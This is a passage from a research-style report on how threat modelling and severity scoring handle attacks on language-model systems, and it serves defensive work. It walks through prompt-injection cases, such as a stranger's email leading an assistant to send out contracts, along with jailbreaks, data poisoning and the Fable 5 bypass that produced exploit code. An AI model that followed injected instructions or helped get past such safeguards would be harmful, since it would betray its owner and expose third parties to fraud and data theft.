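| Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A contract goes out, and the log shows only that the assistant sent it for the owner | Log the request and the content that led to each action |
| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | A file search for one supplier returns another supplier's contract | Limit each search to the relevant folder |
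| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | Someone floods the inbox with very long messages | Limit the number and length of messages processed |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining more access than allowed | The assistant can send any file to any address, so whoever controls it can too | Allow attachments only to addresses the owner has approved |

An analyst could find all of these without knowing anything about language models, and a programmer could write and test the fixes. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, describes a similar case, a flight-booking agent that only fetches records from a company database. Replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE works well on it.

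### Attacks that use permitted flows

A jailbreak by the assistant's owner is much harder to see on the diagram. The owner has logged in and may ask for any letter, including a fraudulent one. The assistant has no trust boundary between the owner and the model. A designer could draw one at the login page, but the owner is authorized to cross it. The diagram also leaves out the victim of the fraud, and the asset under attack is the developer's rule against helping with fraud, which is neither a process nor a data store.

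An injected email crosses a boundary, but it can pass all three checks that Microsoft recommends. Authentication can confirm that the message came from the address it gives, and authorization allows it because anyone may write to the owner. Validation works when a programmer can define valid input, such as a date or an order number, but a valid email can contain almost any sentence, including one that asks for the contracts. The text then reaches the model through data flows that the assistant needs to do its job.

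This is easy to overlook because, as Nagaraja and Bahsi explain, analysts generally trust the components inside a boundary and don't analyse them directly. If the orchestration code and the model sit in the same trusted zone, nobody examines the flow between them, although that is where a stranger's words become part of the model's input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating the assembly of prompts as a security boundary in its own right.

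Adding that boundary helps only if the designer knows which sources to distrust. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of indirect injection, points out that the system's policy determines whether an email, a memory entry or another agent's message counts as trusted, and that both trusted and untrusted sources can contain an injected instruction. It also describes attacks that split an instruction across several inputs, which the agent then combines during an authorised task. An analyst who examines each flow separately could miss such an attack.

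Bishop Fox instead attributes the trouble with agents to their having more than one role on the diagram. The email assistant is a process when it sorts mail and a data store when it keeps notes. To a supplier's agent, it is an outside actor that may be hostile. An analyst who gives it a single symbol will consider only some of the threats. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations therefore start by assuming that their own agents are insider threats.

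### Recording a threat and finding it

STRIDE's six classes describe what an attacker achieves, with little about the technique, so they can cover attacks that nobody had thought of in the 1990s. A defender of STRIDE can classify an injected instruction as tampering, because a stranger has altered the model's input, or as elevation of privilege, because the stranger can now use the owner's permissions.

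*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, takes the first view. It divides tampering into two categories, one for untrusted text that enters the prompt and one for data that reaches the code that runs tools and loads skills. Different components handle the two, so an auditor has to check them separately. A developer who applied these categories to the email assistant would go straight to the orchestration code that adds strangers' messages to the context.

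Filing everything under elevation of privilege is less helpful, because the category then covers two different problems. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes getting round a model's refusal training from misusing an agent's legitimate access. A developer can limit the second by removing permissions, but this won't make the model more likely to refuse to write a fraudulent letter. If both appear on a checklist as "elevation of privilege", someone may fix the permissions and assume that they have also dealt with the jailbreak.

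A threat can fit a STRIDE class, though, even if the class did not help anyone find it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) takes threats to MCP from earlier papers and assigns each to a STRIDE class. Nagaraja and Bahsi first built a list of attacks from two published catalogues and ordinary security knowledge, and identified their threats mainly from that list. Both studies show that STRIDE can record attacks on models, but neither tests whether an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would find it by working through the six classes.

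The same is true of SQL injection. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool suggests injection attacks for a web service that accepts outside data, but only because someone who knew about them added them to the tool. Analysts who use STRIDE also overlook threats in ordinary software. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) evaluated STRIDE with 57 final-year master's students in computer science and concluded that it was relatively time-consuming and that its users tended to miss threats.

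STRIDE can help even an analyst who doesn't discover the attack. Somebody who has never heard of prompt injection can still notice that the email assistant is allowed to send any file to any address, and can remove that permission. This would prevent the theft of the contracts whether the cause was an injection, a software bug or a mistake by the model. The owner's jailbreak can't be stopped by removing a permission in this way, because the harm is in the letter itself and the assistant is meant to write letters. STRIDE therefore protects better against pipeline attacks than against direct attacks through the user's prompt, though it may not reveal the model-level failure in either case.

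### Three methods on a company's email system

A case study from July 2026 comes closest to a practical test. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed with AI in mind to a system much like the email assistant. The system belonged to a small or medium-sized German company, processed customers' emails and PDF attachments, and generated market reports for them. The full diagram of the system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed the four processes that used generative AI and the data flowing in and out of them.

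The methods came from a literature search in June 2025 that returned 337 studies, eight of which passed screening. The AI-as-a-Service Framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn sorts attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts to the diagram and has a software tool that suggests threats from published catalogues.

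The researchers compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in systems built on language models. One of the ten risks did not apply to this system. The table shows which of the other nine each method found anywhere in the four processes or their data flows.

| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service Framework (based on STRIDE) | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
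| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The STRIDE-based method did not identify prompt injection, the most obvious threat to a system that reads strangers' email. Its list does include evasion attacks, which the researchers describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. That description could cover prompt injection, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not count it because they gave credit only when a threat clearly matched an OWASP category. A specialist might have made the connection, but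 a developer new to the subject would probably not learn from the word "evasion" that a customer's PDF could contain instructions the model would follow.

The gap for excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more power than its task needs, is more surprising because an ordinary STRIDE analyst should already be looking for excess permissions. Improper output handling, in which other software uses the model's output without checking it, also resembles a familiar programming mistake. So the methods missed some risks in the software around the model as well as some in the model.

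Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the three methods and rated each on seven aspects, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on all seven. The developers most valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have caught leaks through cloud services on its own. To adopt such a method, the developers wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to their task-tracking system.

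That reaction is some evidence that working developers can learn something new from a list of AI threats. The ratings are weaker evidence, because the developers had not used any of the methods. The report also showed them how many OWASP risks each method had covered, which could easily have influenced their opinion of how well it found AI threats.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one system and that matching threats to OWASP's categories took judgement. The study also didn't include plain STRIDE, so it can't show how much the AI-specific additions helped. The researchers applied the methods themselves, already knowing OWASP's list. ADMIn names prompt injection as a type of attack, and they found it in all four processes. The comparison therefore mostly measures what each method's list contained.

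### New classes, layers and prompts

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE by redefining its classes. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data through queries, and elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety rules. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name in 2021 for a method that looks for threats to the components of a machine-learning system at each stage of its life.) The new definitions direct analysts to the model, but an analyst who followed them strictly might overlook tampering with ordinary files.

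Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method, STRIDE-AI, in a test environment on one chatbot that ran on Llama 3 8B and read customers' emails. The analysis identified indirect injection as a serious threat, and 50 attack prompts, each run three times, succeeded 80% of the time. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the email text, and the success rate fell to 15%. These results test the two fixes but give little evidence of STRIDE-AI's ability to find threats, since nobody analysed the chatbot with ordinary STRIDE for comparison, and indirect injection was already a well-known risk for such a system.

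*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six classes and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, and the poisoning of an agent's context. Adding a class is a simple way to help analysts remember these attacks, because they have to consider it along with the others. The new class overlaps with the existing ones, since a false note planted in the email assistant's memory is both an agent-specific attack and tampering.

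ASTRIDE is also a program that automates the analysis. Several image-reading models examine the diagram, and a language model combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated examples, reserving a sixth for testing, but they don't report what share of the threats in the test examples the models found. They show sample outputs instead. On one diagram, a model identified only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also identified context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. This suggests training helped, but a few chosen examples can't establish the accuracy the paper claims.

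MAESTRO, introduced by the AI researcher Ken Huang, organises the analysis by seven layers of an agent system instead of by class of threat. The layers are the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of other agents and outside services. They help an analyst remember components that a simple diagram might omit. When Bishop Fox applies MAESTRO to its flight-booking agent, a poisoned company document goes in the data layer, and an airline's reply telling the agent to skip the approval step goes in the ecosystem layer.

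In both examples the layer records the route of the attack, but the failure is in the model, which accepts a false claim in one case and follows a stranger's instructions in the other. Bishop Fox's list of common threats to the model layer includes theft, backdoors and poisoned training data, but it doesn't name jailbreaks or prompt injection. An analyst could therefore complete all seven layers and still treat injection as a fault in the airline's connection.

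In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested MAESTRO on a prototype agent that monitors computer networks. They carried out two of the threats they had identified, overloading the agent with replayed traffic and altering its log of past events. Both degraded its performance. But ordinary STRIDE has a class for each, denial of service and tampering, so the experiment gives no reason to think MAESTRO's layers revealed anything new. The paper also assigns some threats to layers called "Perception" and "Planning", which are not among the seven in MAESTRO.

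Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on threat modelling, no longer tries to fit these threats into STRIDE's classes. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) contains eight reminders for the parts of a system that use a language model, including prompt injection, problems with training data, and over-reliance on the model's answers. STRIDE still applies to the system as a whole. Shostack intends the reminders to start a search for specific threats and warns that a threat, once found, may not fit neatly under any of them. The method therefore treats finding threats and recording them as separate tasks. Shostack reports no test of it, and designed it for companies that use models, not for those that train them.

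### Catalogues of known attacks

All of these methods depend on lists of known attacks, and a few lists supply most of the attacks. One is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks by how common, serious and easy to exploit they are. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) summarises an older edition, which includes model theft but not the leakage of system prompts. The edition used in the German case study has a separate entry for that leakage. A method can thus lose coverage when OWASP revises its list, even if the method itself stays the same. OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which Pivot Point Security (2026) recommends as a guide to the most critical risks of agents.

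MITRE ATLAS, a larger framework maintained by a US nonprofit research organisation, grouped 58 attack techniques under 14 tactics as of April 2025. The tactics are the steps by which an attacker moves from scouting a target to stealing its data. Six of the techniques were specific to language models. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list prompt injection under four tactics: getting into a system, staying there, avoiding its defences and gaining privileges. Listing it under several tactics suits attacks on agents better than putting it in a single STRIDE class, because one injected email may give an attacker access and leave behind a note that preserves it.

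ATLAS has gaps too. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared it with an older OWASP list and found that it had no direct equivalent for insecure output handling, excessive agency or over-reliance. ThreatFinderAI, which draws on ATLAS, missed the first two in the case study. That may be a coincidence, since the other two methods also missed them, but we would expect it if analysts mostly find what their catalogue contains.

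NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, described earlier, covers attacks on training and model theft in more detail, but an analyst still has to work out which attacks apply to a particular diagram.

A catalogue is only as good as its coverage of real attacks, which is hard to measure. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, covering 65.3%. But the threats came from about 1,700 candidates that a generative AI model produced and a certified practitioner then reviewed, so the score partly measures agreement with that model. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat. If both results use the same measure, they contradict each other, because a framework that covers at most half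 of each category can't reach 65.3% overall.

Jedrzejewski and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. A good benchmark would need systems that testers had already attacked to confirm their weaknesses, and analysts who didn't know what those weaknesses were. Testers could then count the real threats each method led analysts to find, the false alarms, and the hours spent. None of the studies here made this comparison for attacks on language models.

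### What a signature can verify

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found no supply-chain threats with any of the three methods, although software companies have well-developed checks for such threats. The most basic is a digital signature. The supplier uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of a file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The customer recomputes the fingerprint and uses the supplier's public key to check that it matches the signed one. If anyone has changed even one weight in a model file since the supplier signed it, the fingerprints will differ.

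This catches a doctored copy of a model on a download site, even if nobody understands what the altered weights do. It also catches a program hidden in a model file after signing. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, describes such malware, which runs when the customer loads the model. A similar check would have stopped the Plugin4Shell attack, which slipped unreviewed plug-in code past coding agents.

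A signature doesn't help if the attacker has the supplier's key. A provenance record, which lists the source code, data and build process that produced a file, can help in some of these cases. An attacker who publishes a false version of a program may be able to sign it, but will find it harder to produce a matching record from a build system they don't control. The record is only as reliable as that system, and the attack on Cline began inside the project's own automated jobs.

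Neither check shows whether the supplier's data was safe to begin with. Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents on the web, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and a reputable publisher collects them in a dataset. The publisher signs the dataset, the developer verifies the signature and trains a model, and the customer verifies the developer's signature on the weights. Every check succeeds because nobody has altered anything since it was signed. *LLM in the Middle* therefore treats poisoned data and tampered components as separate kinds of attack.

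Nagaraja and Bahsi's analysis of the medical assistant has the same limit. They drew the source of the model as an external entity and considered whether it was genuine and whether they could prove what it had sent. They left the risk of poisoned training data to the contract with the supplier. A contract may settle who pays for the damage, but it won't help a hospital notice a backdoor. Shostack suggests considering the quality of the training data when choosing a model, which is sensible but difficult when developers reveal little about their data. A provenance record is more useful after someone discovers the poisoning, since it can identify other models trained on the same dataset.

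These checks are even less able to detect jailbreaks. FAR.AI's testers jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, on the model that the company meant to provide. The jailbreaks would have worked just as well even if the model's weights had a valid signature and a complete provenance record.

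## Can vulnerability records and severity scores describe attacks on a model?

When somebody finds a flaw in software, users need to know whether their version is affected, how serious the flaw is and whether a fix exists. Two public systems help them. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that gives each flaw a number, a description and a list of affected products and versions. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Both work best when a particular version has an identifiable flaw that a later version can remove.

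### What a record needs

A vulnerability record could easily describe the forged clicks that started tasks in Claude for Chrome, but not a jailbreak that works by persuasion.

| What a record needs | Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | Jailbreak by a persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The extension doesn't check that a person clicked | The model's refusals don't cover every plausible reason for asking |
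| Affected versions | Those without the check | Every model it works on, though success rates differ |
| A way to confirm it | Send a forged click and see whether the task starts | Send many messages, and agree on what counts as a harmful answer |
| The fix | One line of code that rejects forged clicks | More training or a new classifier, which makes success rarer |
| When the case closes | When users have the update | No definite point |

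Most of the ordinary bugs in agent software, including Plugin4Shell, are like the forged clicks.

Some direct attacks also fit. If somebody puts a doctored model on a download site, a record can include the file's fingerprint and advice to replace it. Indirect injection fits only in part, because the pipeline delivers the attack but the failure is in the model. The catalogue still includes such cases. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses CVE-2024-5184 as its example of direct injection and CVE-2025-46059 as its example of indirect injection. Such a record can identify an application that lets an injection do harm, so that its developer can close that route. A record for the model's general tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources would be much harder to write, because there is no fixed version to recommend.

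### What bug bounties accept

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, where they have them. These programmes accept familiar security failures, such as stolen company data, faulty authentication and access to other people's accounts. An injection that exposes someone's email should qualify under such rules because the company can judge it by the result, whereas a jailbreak that gives its own user a forbidden answer doesn't expose anyone's account.

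Google justifies the exclusion by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, which let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A jailbreak may take longer to fix than a software bug, but that is a poor reason for having nowhere to report one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

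OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade under rules they can't see. A public record lets everyone affected learn about a flaw, and this arrangement loses that benefit, which is one of the main ones. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but it isn't clear that the agreements allow a researcher to tell the other companies.

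Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Submitters can also tell other affected developers and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though the programme doesn't pay. Techniques that reveal the system prompt are out of scope because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure after the US government restricted Fable 5 in June. They also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for a future lawsuit, but their support for this is indirect.

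### Fifty-six attacks with similar scores

An analyst can try to score an attack's severity even without a CVE record. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven groups. The groups included jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft.

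The researchers assessed the attacks with CVSS and three other schemes. DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating produce numbers, while SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) sorts flaws by criteria such as whether anyone is already exploiting them. Three AI systems rated every attack on every factor, and the researchers combined the ratings and reviewed the reasoning. To measure how much each factor varied across the attacks, they divided the standard deviation by the mean for the numerical schemes and used entropy for the others. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same value.

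The scores varied little, even though the attacks differed greatly. The rigid categories in CVSS did worse than more general factors. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing schemes are inadequate for these attacks and that language models need their own.

CVSS's design makes this result plausible. Half of the score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit, based on whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the attack needs special conditions, what privileges it requires, and whether a victim has to do something. Nearly every attack on a hosted chatbot comes over the network from someone with an ordinary account or none.

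The other half of CVSS measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the company's data may remain secret and unaltered while the service keeps running. A literal reading of CVSS would give this jailbreak a score of 0, because the people in danger are outside the system it rates.

The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Averaging three ratings tends to pull scores towards the middle, which could produce some of the uniformity. The researchers checked their method on nine known software flaws, and the combined CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly for seven. But those flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, and the AI systems may have seen their public scores in training, whereas the 56 attacks had no such scores to see.

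The study also rated techniques, whereas CVSS rates a flaw in a product. The same injection might do nothing to a chatbot without tools but erase an email assistant's files, so anyone giving the technique a single score has to assume which kind of system it targets.

### A path through a hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to this study by scoring whole routes through a system. They use the medical assistant from their earlier STRIDE analysis, and draw a tree for each of three goals: interfering with treatment, leaking patient records and making the records unavailable. An attacker first has to get into a position to attack, then carry out the attack. Each step borrows the exploitability of a similar flaw in the CVE catalogue, using the CVSS 3.1 formula

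E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

The attacker's first step in the path for prompt injection against treatment advice is to gain control of what reaches the model. The tree gives five ways to do this, and the table shows the exploitability of each before and after a full set of defences.

| Way in | Before | Defence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
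| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | Tie each session to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | Stronger login checks and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Limit what each key can do | 0.90 |

The attacker can choose the easiest way in, so this step scores 3.89, the maximum of the five. The injection also scores 3.89, because it works over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a victim:

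8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The attacker has to complete both steps, so the path gets the lower of the two scores, which is again 3.89. The impact is counted only at the end. Altered medical advice counts as high damage to integrity, which CVSS represents as 0.56, and no damage to confidentiality or availability. That gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. Adding this to 3.89 and rounding up gives 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

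An attack on the orchestration also scores 7.5, though it is a much more conventional software attack, in which the attacker might exploit weak authentication to insert an unauthorised task. Thirteen of the 15 paths in the three trees score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5.

Scoring whole paths therefore did not separate the threats much better than scoring each threat individually. The method almost guarantees this, because 3.89 is the highest exploitability score the formula allows, and a path that follows the easiest way in usually gets that score. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their choice of serious attacks from the network and of one high impact for each goal. They argue that the important number is how far a defence lowers the score.

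| Defences added | Prompt injection | Orchestration attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Against the main ways in | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Against every way in | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Against the attack itself | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Against both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

These figures do help show where extra work stops helping. Once the hospital has secured every entry point, having a person approve important actions doesn't lower the injection score any further. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend considering human approval as a last resort.

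The scores for injection are also misleading because the calculation requires every injection to begin with one of the five ways in. The paper describes indirect attacks in which somebody poisons a knowledge base that the assistant reads. A stranger who can edit a source the hospital trusts doesn't need any of the five, and neither does one who emails the email assistant. If the injection step kept its original exploitability, a path that bypassed all five would still score 7.5 after the hospital had put all five defences in place.

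The method also treats the model's resistance as almost all or nothing, because attack complexity in CVSS can only be low or high. Cleaning up the input and marking untrusted text changes it to high, which reduces the injection's exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22. A defence that stopped half of injections would lower the score by the same amount as one that stopped 99%. CVSS also can't record whether a model has memorised patient records, so Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that it has when they score attempts to extract them. They suggest that the newer CVSS 4.0 may handle some features of language models better, but they haven't tested this.

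The trees are more useful than the severity scores. An engineer can see from the trees that device checks won't fix a badly designed orchestrator, even though that flaw and the one device checks are meant to fix both score 7.5.

### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026, the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks became a problem for the US government as well as for security teams. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then reported a bypass that got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities, but to write exploit code for only one.

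The government learned of Amazon's report, and on Friday, June 12, it put both models under export controls. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the White House sent its letter at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

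At the time, Anthropic called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes tests of the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic names, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

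The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the reported technique also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could do the same work. The fix shows that a developer can quickly suppress one technique, but it probably did little to reduce what an attacker could get from publicly available models.

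Anthropic had an interest in finding that the bypass was minor, and it published its conclusions without the full report. Still, the comparison with other models is relevant, because if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, removing Fable 5 wouldn't have protected anyone from this particular misuse. The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards would stop a different technique from reaching its more advanced abilities.

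Jailbreaks in leading models were not unusual by then. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours. If every jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, few models could stay available, so governments and developers need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

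### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding the scores on four axes:

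- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for work at the level of a domain expert, or work that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
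- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

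CJS is better than a CVSS base score for rating jailbreaks because it depends on what other tools an attacker has. It also partly reflects how often a technique works, since a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower on ease of weaponisation.

But rating a jailbreak by what it adds to the alternatives can understate the risk. Suppose two companies' models can both find a rare kind of vulnerability, and attackers learn to jailbreak both. If the baseline includes what a jailbroken competitor can do, each company could say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, and both jailbreaks would score zero. A jailbreak's rating can also fall because another developer releases a less protected model, even though nothing has become safer.

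The June bypass would probably score zero or close to it, given what Anthropic found about weaker models. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic had made to the government. This is a reason for someone outside Anthropic to check how the scale treats harder cases, even if the argument is right.

CJS also captures little of the harm from attacks on an agent's users. An injection that makes an email assistant send out its owner's contracts gives the attacker no new hacking ability, so it would score zero, even though the theft might ruin the owner's business.

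Other groups have proposed scales with a different scope. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by the security group 0DIN, sets out a numerical score modelled on CVSS for comparing jailbreaks across models, topics and scenarios. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by July, covers data poisoning and manipulation of models as well as jailbreaks, and focuses first on the risks of agents, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project. It is therefore better suited than CJS to scoring the theft of the contracts.

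Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale in November that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. If the large developers agreed on a scale, reports would be easier to compare, though the companies would still be rating failures of their own products.

### Who scores, and what they score

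Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Resilient Cyber makes a similar objection to CJS, comparing it to software vendors running the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities.

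The draft has one protection against this. After adding up the scores, a developer may not lower the final level but may raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another. However, the developer also judges the capability gain, and a zero there ends the process before this rule applies, so a company could play down a jailbreak by scoring its capability gain as zero.

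Developers have information that outsiders lack, including logs of who has used a technique. They can also test a report quickly against many models, as Anthropic did in June. These advantages justify involving developers, but not giving them the final decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale and want companies to publish their grading rules and let independent experts hear appeals. For the longer term, they propose an outside clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, tell every affected developer and set a deadline before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July, university researchers released an early tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

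FAR.AI's leaderboard provides a partial outside check, since it measures what a jailbreak costs without relying on the developer's own grading. But it rates a model's safeguards as a whole, so a company can't use it to decide how urgently to respond to one new report.

An independent scorer would still have to decide what to assume about the system around the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that can change a company's live systems. CJS rates what the technique makes available to an attacker, but not what a particular agent can read or do.

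Software security has had the same problem with CVSS. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has dropped federal repair deadlines based on CVSS and now uses SSVC decisions instead. The change reflected complaints that severity scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but it relies on CVE records and observed attacks, so it can't easily be applied to jailbreaks that have no CVE record.

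The hospital trees do include what the attacker can reach, because they assign the damage to the goal at the end of each path. The company running the email assistant could similarly start from a published jailbreak or injection and work out which files and accounts it would expose. But Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't make the effort, because most never adjusted CVSS scores to their own systems either.

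## Which attacks do defences built into the pipeline stop, and which do they leave?

Even if an attacker misleads the model, the company running the email assistant can limit what the attacker gains. Defences built into the pipeline do this by putting the important rules in ordinary code around the model, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the strict aim that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

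*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects these defences with the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in 1972. A reference monitor is a program that must check every access to a protected resource, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Nobody can verify a language model in this way, so the check has to be separate code.

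### Rules around the model

The simplest rule, least privilege, is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, such as sending mail only to approved addresses. Progent is a system that applies such rules to each tool call. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in which agents use simulated email, banking and other services. Progent cut the success rate of indirect injections from 39.9% to 1.0%.

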